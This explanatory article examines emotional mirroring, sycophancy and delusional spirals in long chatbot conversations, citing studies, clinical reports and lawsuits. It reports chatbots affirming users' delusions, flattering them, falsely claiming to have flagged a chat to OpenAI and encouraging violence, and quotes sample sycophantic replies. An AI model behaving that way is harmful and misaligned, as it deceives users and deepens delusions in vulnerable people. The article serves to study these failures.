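# Emotional mirroring and mutual escalation in long chatbot conversations

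## What are emotional mirroring and mutual escalation?

Emotional mirroring means replying with the same emotion the other party has just expressed, at a similar intensity. People often do this with each other, and so do chatbots (programs such as ChatGPT or Replika that hold conversations). Mutual escalation is a rise in emotional intensity or conviction over several turns (a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply), in which each party's messages push the other's further. De-escalation is a fall in intensity or conviction that the other party's replies help bring about.

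A single mirroring reply is usually harmless and often kind. The worry is that a user's anger, fear, despair or grandiosity can stay intense or grow over a long conversation. In the worst reported cases, such conversations accompanied delusions, violence and suicide.

### Three replies to one angry message

A user might write to a chatbot: "Dana sent me the sales figures an hour late again and I looked like an idiot in front of the whole team. I'm furious. She's trying to push me out." The message contains a feeling (fury) and a belief (that Dana is trying to push the user out), and a reply can treat the two differently.

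Suppose the chatbot answers, "Ugh, that is infuriating! An hour late, again, with everyone watching! I'd be boiling!" This is mirroring, because the chatbot expresses about as much anger as the user did and makes no claim about Dana's motives.

Suppose the chatbot instead answers, "That sounds humiliating, and it makes sense that you're angry. I can't tell from a late file what Dana intended, though. Has she said why it was late?" This reply validates the user's anger by acknowledging it as understandable, without endorsing the belief behind it. The reply is also much calmer than the user's message, so a chatbot can validate a feeling without mirroring it.

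A worse reply would be "You have every right to be furious, and you're right about Dana. People who keep doing this know exactly what they're doing. She wants you gone." Here the chatbot also validates the belief, which means affirming that what a person thinks is true or that what they plan is right. If the user writes back "I knew it, she's been sabotaging me since spring", and the chatbot helps collect more incidents that fit, mutual escalation is under way. In this case, it is mainly conviction that rises. Anger may rise too, but not necessarily, since people can become calmer as they become more certain.

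The reply about Dana is also sycophantic. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The reply agrees with the user, though one late file is poor evidence of a plot. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a set of test conversations for chatbots, includes nearly the same situation: a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If the team lead later produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to withholding the work, a model that still refuses to change its view has failed. Whether agreement is sycophantic therefore depends on whether the reasons support it.

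Pulipaka and colleagues score how a model handles a user's beliefs separately from how it handles their feelings, because some earlier tests counted warmth towards an upset user as a kind of yielding. Their example is a man who thinks the earth is flat and was just humiliated for it in front of his peers. A good reply tells him that the earth is round and is kind about the humiliation, so an accurate physics lecture that ignores his distress is inadequate.

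It is harder to say when validating a feeling becomes amplifying it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides sycophancy into informational (agreeing with false facts), cognitive (agreeing with doubtful interpretations) and affective (uncritically mirroring or reinforcing an emotion). Its example of the affective kind is a chatbot telling a user who is furious at a colleague that they are absolutely right to be that angry and that anyone would feel the same. The paper says this amplifies the anger, which seems too strong, because the reply endorses the degree of anger but doesn't go beyond what the user expressed, and people often console each other in those words. *FIGS* gives a more usable test in its rule that a reply should represent the user's experience accurately, which excludes calling a frustrated user "traumatized". By that standard, amplification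 begins when the reply describes or expresses a stronger feeling than the user did.

The degree of validation matters for beliefs too. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) wrote replies to stories of conflict at five levels (critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and "hyper-sycophantic") and collected about 1,000 valid questionnaires on them. Ratings of trust and competence were lower at both ends of the scale than in between. This fits their view that validation supports rapport until it becomes excessive. But the participants had only read about the conflicts, and people in the middle of a quarrel may welcome flattery more.

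### How people affect each other's feelings

When two people talk, they tend to pick up each other's tone and pace, and a listener who shows a little of the speaker's feeling usually seems attentive. This is how mirroring builds rapport, the sense of being on good terms and understood. A listener who shows no feeling can make matters worse, and a user can escalate even when a chatbot doesn't mirror them. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes a pattern of "escalation mismatch", in which the user moves from ambivalence to provocation while the assistant's replies stay flat.

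In co-regulation, one person's steadiness helps to calm another, as when a parent speaks slowly to a crying child or a friend stays calm on the phone with an angry caller. Psychotherapists do something similar deliberately. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026), a paper on emotional validation in dialogue systems, draws on Linehan (1997) for the idea that recognising and acknowledging another person's state reduces negative feeling and strengthens the bond between therapist and client. Clinical validation covers thoughts and actions as well as emotions. This is one source of confusion about the word, because a therapist can acknowledge a thought without agreeing with it. The paper also warns that models may validate too early, too often, or without enough evidence that validation is called for.

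The psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term co-rumination for conversations in which friends repeatedly go over a problem and dwell on how bad it feels. *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas*, a study of depression in young adults, gives the example of friends who analyze a girl's fight with her boyfriend from every angle, or who urge each other to keep speculating about why someone didn't invite them to a party.

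Co-rumination feels like support, and in part it is. Among girls, it predicts both better friendships and more symptoms of depression and anxiety over time, both of which in turn predict more co-rumination. Boys who co-ruminate get the better friendships without the rise in symptoms. *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination*, a trial among Dutch schoolgirls, reports from earlier research that anger, sadness and nervousness increase while the friends are talking, particularly when neither of them moves towards distraction or solving the problem. *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents’ Social Networks* gives co-rumination as a likely reason why support from friends sometimes intensifies the effects of stress.

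This evidence is about adolescents and their friends, so it can't settle what happens between an adult and a chatbot. But it does show that a conversation can be warm and welcome and still be bad for the person having it. The effect is probably worse for chatbot users, because friends get tired of the subject or have to go to bed, and chatbots don't.

### A simple loop

A little arithmetic helps in separating matching from amplifying. The following is an illustration, and the numbers in it are made up. Put the intensity of a feeling on a scale from 0 to 10. Assume that each reply returns a fixed fraction *r* of the intensity the user has just expressed, and that the user then adopts the intensity of the reply. After *n* turns the user's intensity equals the starting intensity multiplied by *r* to the power *n*. With a start at 6, five turns look like this:

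| Fraction returned | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1.1 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 9.7 |

The difference between 1.0 and 1.1 would be hard to notice in any one reply, but within five turns it raises the user's anger from fairly high to nearly the top of the scale.

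In the middle row, exact matching keeps the feeling at the same intensity. Anger normally fades, so a conversation that stays at 6 may have done harm if the user would otherwise have cooled to 2. A search of chat logs only for rising intensity will miss this harm.

People don't fully adopt another party's mood. Suppose the user's anger starts at 6 and would shrink to 0.9 of its level each turn if left alone, but the user ends up halfway between that reduced level and the anger in the chatbot's reply. If the chatbot exactly matches the user's anger, that anger falls by 5 per cent a turn and reaches 4.6 after five turns, compared with 3.5 if left alone. Matching therefore slows the cooling but doesn't stop it. To keep the anger at 6, the chatbot would have to return 1.1 times the user's anger. Whether mirroring sustains a feeling thus depends on how far users follow the replies, which researchers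 would need to estimate from real chats with a statistical model of mutual influence.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

In a chatbot, the fraction returned depends on how the system generates text. It uses a large language model, a neural network first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a paper by psychiatrists and AI researchers, describes how the model produces a reply, and a primer in the 2025 preprint by Dohnány and colleagues adds detail. On every turn, the model receives the whole conversation so far, along with standing instructions from the company and sometimes the user, and often stored memories about the user. All of this text is called the context, and the model generates its reply token by token as a probable continuation of it. An ordinary chatbot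 of this kind has no mood that persists between messages, so anything that carries over does so as text. After one furious message and one furious reply, the model is continuing a document that already contains two furious passages, including one it wrote.

After that first stage, a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In preference training, they push the model towards replies that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate more highly. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters score sample replies and developers use the scores to adjust the model. These scores are only a rough measure of how good a reply is. Raters, like other people, tend to prefer hearing that they are right, and Dohnány and colleagues argue that chatbots may learn to validate beliefs because validation feels good to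 the rater in the short term.

### The comparison with folie à deux

Dohnány and colleagues combine these pieces into a loop that reinforces beliefs. The chatbot validates what the user thinks, the user becomes more confident, and the user's more confident messages enter the context and shape the next reply. They write that at the extreme, the result resembles *folie à deux*, a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

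*Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* traces the condition to Lasègue and Falret, who described it in 1877. In their account, a "primary", who has a psychotic illness and dominates the relationship, passes a delusion to a "secondary", who was mentally sound beforehand. The two live closely together, cut off from others, and the secondary's delusion fades quickly after separation. *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters* lists several forms that later psychiatrists distinguished. In *folie imposée*, the delusion passes from an ill person to a well one, as in Lasègue and Falret's account. In *folie simultanée*, two predisposed people who are close develop the same psychosis at the same time. In *folie communiquée*, the recipient resists the delusion for a long time, then adopts it and keeps it even after separation. In *folie induite*, someone already psychotic takes on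 new delusions from another patient.

A chatbot fits none of these well, partly because the condition requires two believers. Dohnány and colleagues make no strong claim that a chatbot believes anything. They use "belief" as shorthand for its capacity to play the part of someone who does.

The roles don't line up either. A user who brings a delusion to a chatbot that goes along with it is in the position of the primary, but the user is the one harmed. This matters for treatment because, in the case of the twin sisters, the secondary's delusions subsided soon after separation while the primary remained psychotic. Closing the app should help quickly if the user corresponds to the secondary, but the analogy gives no reason to expect that if the user corresponds to the primary. The chatbot's part in the delusion ends at once, since a new conversation without stored memory contains nothing of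 the old one.

The isolation does carry over. Du and colleagues point out that human flattery often has an audience that may laugh at it. A conversation with a chatbot normally has no bystanders, so nobody else is there to doubt the story about Dana.

### Why "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis

Newspapers usually call the extreme cases "AI psychosis". In TechRadar's *Do you have ‘AI psychosis’?*, the psychologist Genevieve Bartuski notes that the term isn't in the DSM-5-TR or the ICD, the manuals clinicians use for diagnosis, and that she wouldn't put it in a patient's record. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), an interview with the psychiatrist John Torous, also describes it as a media label. Torous expected a wave of such patients in his clinic but never saw one. He and his co-authors think the label covers several distinct things, depending on whether the AI set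 off a delusion, amplified it, helped write it, or was only its subject.

Nielsen and Osler (2026) note in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that writers apply the term "AI psychosis" to people whose existing illness got worse, people who seem to have become ill through the chatbot, and people who fell in love with one. One published definition is so broad that it would include someone with an anxiety disorder whose worry and insomnia got worse but whose grasp of reality is intact. Grouping cases by the subject of the belief doesn't help either. A person may be convinced that the neighbours are spying on them because of schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, and these may need different treatment. Convictions about an AI can likewise have different causes that may need different treatment.

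Clinicians have started using the label "AI psychosis", even though it isn't a recognised disorder. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a study by clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center who, unlike Torous, had noticed a rise in patients with AI-related delusions. They searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients and found that such cases were rare overall.

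"Delusional spiral" is a narrower term for a long conversation in which a user's implausible belief grows more elaborate and more firmly held while the chatbot affirms it. Anyone with the chat log can check whether that happened without diagnosing the user.

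## What happened in the reported cases?

In most of the reported cases, the chat logs are private and the public has seen only the passages that a plaintiff's lawyers chose to quote. Those lawyers have no reason to quote replies in which the chatbot urged caution. Two cases have better evidence. A former OpenAI researcher read the whole transcript of Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, and psychiatrists in San Francisco had both the chat logs and the medical history of a patient they call Ms. A. Nearly all the cases involve GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024 that became notorious for flattery, especially after an update in April 2025.

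### Grandiosity: Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history, began by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that would change the world. He had doubts, and once asked ChatGPT whether it was just hyping him up. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who summarise press reports of several such cases for a psychiatry podcast, write that he repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real and that ChatGPT reassured him over fifty times.

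The discovery also frightened him, because the new mathematics would have had grave implications for mankind if true. After about three weeks he stopped believing in it with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, according to Fortune (2025). He was shaken and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder. Gemini may have helped because it is a different model, or just because it started a new conversation, while ChatGPT was continuing a very long one that already treated the discovery as real. Asking ChatGPT the same question in a new window would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

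Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for nearly four years, obtained the transcript from Brooks. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that it is longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined. Adler found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs*, reports that Adler began to doubt his own expertise after reading the logs. If the chatbot could unsettle someone who had worked on it, Brooks could hardly have known better. The false claim may also have done harm, because a user who thinks that staff are already reviewing a conversation has less reason to ask anyone else for help.

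Brooks has since sued OpenAI. So has a Wisconsin man with no earlier diagnosis who came to believe that he could bend time. He spent more than 60 days in hospital, according to the complaint described in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025).

### Fear: Stein-Erik Soelberg

Stein-Erik Soelberg was a 56-year-old former technology worker in Greenwich, Connecticut, with a history of alcohol abuse and a past suicide attempt. *KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025) summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of his case. Soelberg's use of ChatGPT was unremarkable at first but became delusional within a few months. When he described feeling observed, ChatGPT told him that he was right to feel watched. The reply was phrased as validation of a feeling, but it also validated his belief that other people were watching him. Keith Sakata,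 a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, evaluated the chat transcripts and saw a typical course of psychosis, with persecutory and religious delusions.

The family's lawyers allege in a federal complaint, quoted in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, that ChatGPT told Soelberg he had uncovered a global conspiracy to simulate an alien invasion. They say it later told him that his friends were trying to kill him, and that his mother, Suzanne Adams, was spying on him and had also tried to kill him. If the complaint has the order right, the supposed enemies became steadily closer to him, from distant conspirators to his own mother. In August 2025, Soelberg killed his mother, who was 83, and then himself.

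In the federal case, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate because his mother's estate was already suing in state court over the same events. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o encouraged harm to others is a different question from whether it encouraged Soelberg to harm himself.

### Elation and despair: John Jacquez and Michael Lines

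John Jacquez, a 34-year-old from the San Francisco Bay Area, has schizoaffective disorder, an illness that combines psychotic symptoms with episodes of mania or depression. He had been hospitalised for it three times before he encountered ChatGPT. He told Futurism that he had been stable from 2019 to 2024, and that in earlier episodes he had recognised his delusional thoughts and sought treatment himself. He says he didn't notice that he was starting to get worse when he was using ChatGPT.

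He had used ChatGPT instead of a search engine for some time without trouble. After the release of GPT-4o, he asked it for feedback on a "mathematical cosmology" he thought he had found while writing a book about religion. His family were sceptical, but ChatGPT told him the work was important. "I felt great at the time," he said. He went into hospital in September 2024 and kept using the chatbot afterwards.

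In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to all of a user's past conversations. Within a day, according to transcripts in a lawsuit, ChatGPT told one man that it was a conscious spiritual being called Amari, brought to life by his cosmology. Over the following days it called him a prophet. He stopped sleeping, destroyed many of his belongings and became aggressive towards his family, then spent about four weeks in hospital and intensive outpatient care. The timing suggests that the memory upgrade made his psychosis worse, but by his own account he was already psychotic before the upgrade.

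In May he told ChatGPT that he had seen the Virgin Mary while in hospital and short of sleep. ChatGPT rejected the medical explanation he had supplied, telling him, "That vision was not hallucination — it was revelation." He began to doubt his delusions in August 2025, when OpenAI briefly retired GPT-4o and the less sycophantic GPT-5 responded to him differently. This account rests on his complaint, transcripts selected by his lawyers, and an interview. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to Futurism. Futurism has also reported on a man with schizophrenia who became obsessed with Microsoft's Copilot and was later jailed, then hospitalized against his will.

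Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) describes how Michael Lines went from elation to despair over several weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. He believed first that he was Jesus, then that ChatGPT was God, and finally that he should end his life to join it. When he told ChatGPT he was worried that he was being delusional, it persisted. He survived a suicide attempt, and he alleges that ChatGPT tried to draw him back in when he logged on again a few days later. Lines sued OpenAI in July 2026. He has the logs of the conversation, but it took him six months to face reading them.

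Lines's mood turned from elation to despair while the religious belief behind both kept growing. A researcher who tracked only how positive his messages sounded might have mistaken the end of the elation for de-escalation. The family of Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old Alabama woman who died by suicide, also blames her death on delusions that it says GPT-4o fostered. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Contributed to Alabama Woman's Suicide* (2026) records the suit, and this account is also the plaintiffs' allegation.

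### Anger: Alex Taylor and an anonymous stalking case

There are fewer reports of rising anger. The clearest concerns Alex Taylor, a Florida man who fell in love with a ChatGPT persona called Juliet. He came to believe that OpenAI had killed her, and he wanted revenge. Drawing on press reports, Jutla and colleagues write that ChatGPT called him "the fury no lattice can contain" and encouraged him to spill blood. Police later killed him, in what Jutla and colleagues describe as suicide by police. Praising his fury might count as extreme mirroring, but encouraging bloodshed goes further because it endorses a plan.

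The second case comes from an anonymous woman's complaint against OpenAI, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes at length. Her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, became convinced that he had found a cure for sleep apnea. When nobody took the work seriously, ChatGPT told him that powerful forces were watching him, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*. This may be a common route from grandiosity to fear, because hidden enemies would explain why everyone ignores a great discovery.

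In July 2025 she told him to stop using ChatGPT and see a professional. He asked ChatGPT, and its reply described him as a "level 10 in sanity". He then used it to write clinical-looking reports that portrayed her as disturbed and dangerous, and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. In August, OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". A human reviewer restored it the next day. She reported him to OpenAI in November. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and, she says, did nothing more. Police arrested him in January 2026. Prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, but he was unfit to stand trial.

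Death threats imply anger, though someone can carry out a campaign of harassment coldly. The plaintiff was the target of the conversations but did not take part in them. OpenAI agreed to part of what she asked for. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on 13 April 2026 a judge ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until at least 6 May.

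### A case with a medical record

The best-documented clinical case comes from *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), a report by psychiatrists who reviewed the patient's chat logs. The patient, Ms. A, was a 26-year-old medical professional who had worked with language models and understood how they operate. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took an antidepressant and a stimulant. She had never been psychotic or manic.

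In one case, a woman started using GPT-4o after a 36-hour "sleep deficit" while on call, mostly for mundane tasks. She also asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness wasn't possible. She kept going through another sleepless night, gave it more details about him, and told it to use "magical realism energy". It produced a long list of his "digital footprints" and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

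She entered a psychiatric hospital several hours later, agitated and believing she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors stopped the stimulant and gave her antipsychotic drugs, and she went home after seven days without delusions. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, now running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep on a flight, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three more days in hospital.

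Pierre and colleagues see evidence both for and against ChatGPT having contributed to her psychosis. The second episode developed largely without its encouragement, which suggests that its role might be coincidental. But the logs from before the first episode show ChatGPT helping to form the delusion, which a television or radio can't do even when a psychotic person believes it is sending them messages. The second episode seems to me only limited evidence of coincidence, because she had stopped her antipsychotic and already had the idea about her brother from the first episode.

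 The neuropsychiatrist Amandeep Jutla, who wasn't involved in her care, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause.

Other clinical reports also involve possible causes besides the chatbot. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot going back three months. The chatbot had told her that a boy returned her feelings, and its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with a fever and confusion after a week of total insomnia, so her doctors also investigated physical causes. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature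 review, concludes that such reports can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do.

### Where the lawsuits stand

In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve suits against OpenAI, including Brooks's, as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). Lawyers had first asked for this in November 2025, when there were eight cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of those eight involved deaths, and that two of the people who died were 16 and 17. The litigation is still at an early stage. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the judge approved the lawyers who will lead the case for the plaintiffs.

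More suits followed in October. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three of them. Two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. The third suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness who died by suicide. His family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations that convinced him life was suffering.

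Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that represents many of the private plaintiffs, similarly alleges on behalf of Hannah Madden that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to "mirror users' emotions". Madden's spiritual beliefs allegedly grew until she was in financial ruin. Mirroring can also arise in training without anyone intending it, so the chats alone can't prove that OpenAI designed the model to do this.

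OpenAI has responded differently to different cases. It blamed the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine on his own "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. When Bowen Wan's parents alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her to reduce her epilepsy medication before she died, the company called the situation heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT, Business Standard reports. In lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued in October 2026 that ChatGPT can't be a defective product because it isn't a product, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026).

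An earlier suit against another company, Character.AI, raised that question. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She blamed his death partly on his emotionally intimate relationship with one of the company's chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge let her claims about design and warnings proceed without deciding whether the chatbot was a product. The parties settled before the court ruled on the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. None of these rulings decides whether a chatbot caused anyone's illness or death.

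### How common is this?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, gives the largest estimates. In a given week, OpenAI estimates, about 0.07 per cent of active users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The same share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The Decoder calculates that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, this comes to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. OpenAI cautions that the estimates are rough and that the groups overlap.

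These figures count people who show a sign of trouble, whatever the cause. Psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts were common long before chatbots, so 800 million users would include many people with them even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some of those users may have been getting good advice. The figures also exclude anyone whose messages looked normal, as Brooks's questions about mathematics might well have for days.

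Medical records have the advantage that a clinician has seen the patient. A research group led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often involving delusions, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. That is 0.07 per cent of the patients, which matches OpenAI's figure only by coincidence, because the Danish number covers almost three years and several kinds of harm, including eating disorders, in people who were already patients.

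Østergaard calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg, because the search could find only what staff had written down, and nobody had systematically asked patients about chatbots. He is probably right that the search missed many. But he thinks part of the rise in such notes came from staff becoming more aware of the technology, so the trend may overstate any growth in harm. The group also found notes on 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

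In October, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) published the newest figure in the Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 and found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, or 0.013 per cent of those who received mental health care. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 and had set off new symptoms in only three previously healthy people. For 17 patients it was a first psychotic episode, but few of the 28 had been entirely well before, since 25 had already taken psychiatric medication.

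OpenAI's figure of 0.07 per cent is about five times as high as Bergson and colleagues' estimate and measures something else, so their claim that the estimate "converges" with it is unconvincing. They also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o, but acknowledge that their design can't show causation. The timing is weak evidence against that model in particular, because more than half of the study period fell after the release and chatbot use was growing throughout.

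The Human Line Project, which Jacquez turned to for help, collects accounts from people who believe a chatbot harmed them or a relative. Its count can show that such cases exist but not how common they are, because the people who come forward aren't a sample of any known population. Someone who reads about the group in a newspaper is much more likely to contact it than someone who is still delusional.

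Researchers can't calculate how often chatbots cause harm without knowing how many of the same people would have become ill anyway. None of these sources has a comparison group of similar people who didn't use a chatbot, or who used one that replied differently. Soelberg drank heavily, Jacquez had a serious illness and Ms. A hadn't slept, and each might have had a crisis in 2025 without ChatGPT. The records also leave out people who never reached a clinic, some of whom died. The true rate could be higher or lower than any of the published percentages.

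## Do chatbots match users' feelings or amplify them?

When researchers score the emotion in each message, chatbots' replies mostly reflect the user's feeling at a lower strength rather than amplifying it. An angry message tends to get a reply that is angrier than the chatbot's usual ones but less angry than the message itself. These scores don't measure whether users leave the conversation angrier or calmer, but the few experiments on that question mostly find that people feel better after a short chat. None of this evidence comes from conversations that ran for weeks, like those in the lawsuits, so it describes ordinary use better than the worst cases.

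### Companion apps in 2022 and 2023

In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied over 30,000 conversations with companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI. Users had posted them on Reddit as screenshots between January 2022 and December 2023. A model that reads images extracted the text, with about 90 per cent accuracy in a check of 200 screenshots. The median conversation has five messages, so a typical screenshot shows only two or three exchanges.

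Chu and colleagues ran every message through a classifier, a small language model trained on Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion. For each of 28 labels, the classifier gives a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the message expresses that emotion. They used eight of the labels.

The emotions in users' and chatbots' messages are clearly correlated. The strongest emotion in a user's message predicted the strongest emotion in the reply far better than chance, and emotions followed more similar courses in real user-chatbot pairs than in random pairs. Chu and colleagues also report an average similarity of 0.46 between the user's eight emotion scores and the chatbot's, and they test whether this exceeds zero. That test means little because none of the scores can be negative, so their similarity can't be either.

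The most informative result comes from a regression that predicts each reply's emotion score from the score of the user message just before it. The second column below gives the slopes that Chu and colleagues found, and the third is calculated from those slopes with simple arithmetic.

| Emotion | Slope | Rise in the reply when the user's score goes from 0.1 to 0.9 | Chatbots' average compared with users' |
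|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.113 | 0.09 | Lower |
| Disgust | 0.118 | 0.09 | Lower |
| Fear | 0.089 | 0.07 | No clear difference |
| Sadness | 0.166 | 0.13 | Higher |
| Surprise | 0.068 | 0.05 | No clear difference |
| Optimism | 0.191 | 0.15 | Higher |
| Love | 0.308 | 0.25 | No clear difference |
| Joy | 0.333 | 0.27 | Higher |

(The paper's text gives the range as 0.089 to 0.333, which overlooks surprise.)

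A positive slope below one means that the reply's emotion rises with the user's, but by less. When a user goes from barely angry to very angry, the reply's anger score rises about a ninth as much as the user's.

A slope isn't the same as the fraction returned in the loop illustration, because replies also have a starting level. Suppose replies score a made-up 0.05 for anger even when the user isn't angry. A user at 0.02 then gets a reply slightly angrier than their own message, while a user at 0.8 gets a reply at about 0.14. With slopes like these, a chatbot can add a little emotion to a calm conversation, but it can't reply more angrily than a furious user writes.

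Chu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that chatbots "amplify affective signals". They base this on replies to a user's first spike, meaning the first message that scores above 0.5 for some emotion. For all eight emotions, these replies scored higher on the emotion that spiked than the chatbots' replies did on average. But this compares the replies with the chatbots' own average, not with the user's message. If chatbots average 0.1 for anger and one replies at 0.2 to a message that scores 0.9, that reply counts as escalation. The test shows that chatbots react to strong emotion, which the slopes already showed. To demonstrate amplification, the study would have to find that replies score higher than the user's message, or that the user's next message scores higher than the last.

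### How far to trust the slopes

Random errors in the users' scores pull the slopes towards zero, so the true slopes are probably somewhat larger. If only half the variation in users' anger scores were real, the true slope for anger would be about 0.23. It would reach one only if nearly nine-tenths of the variation were noise, which seems unlikely. Other errors push the slopes up. In role-play, for example, both parties describe the same scene, and the classifier may be picking up words they share.

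A more important limitation is that the classifier measures its confidence that an emotion is present, not how intense the emotion is. A mild but plain "I'm angry with you" may score close to 1, and a page of rage can't score above 1. If the user and the chatbot both score 0.95, the reply could be far more furious than the message, and the scores would still match. The slopes are therefore good evidence that chatbots track users' feelings but weaker evidence that they don't amplify them, especially at the top of the scale, where amplification would matter most.

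The classifier also does not distinguish anger by its target. In one example from Chu and colleagues, the user claims to have murdered the chatbot's family and the chatbot calls the user a monster. In another, the user swears at the chatbot and it "screams in rage". These are quarrels, mostly fictional ones. A chatbot that gets angry about Dana on the user's behalf is doing something quite different, but both cases involve angry replies to angry users, so the slope combines them.

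People also choose which conversations to post. More than a quarter of the conversations contained a message that OpenAI's moderation tool scored above 0.5 for harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm, which is probably far above the rate in everyday use. It's hard to tell which way this biases the slopes, because users may prefer to post replies that outdo their own outbursts, or deadpan ones that they find funnier.

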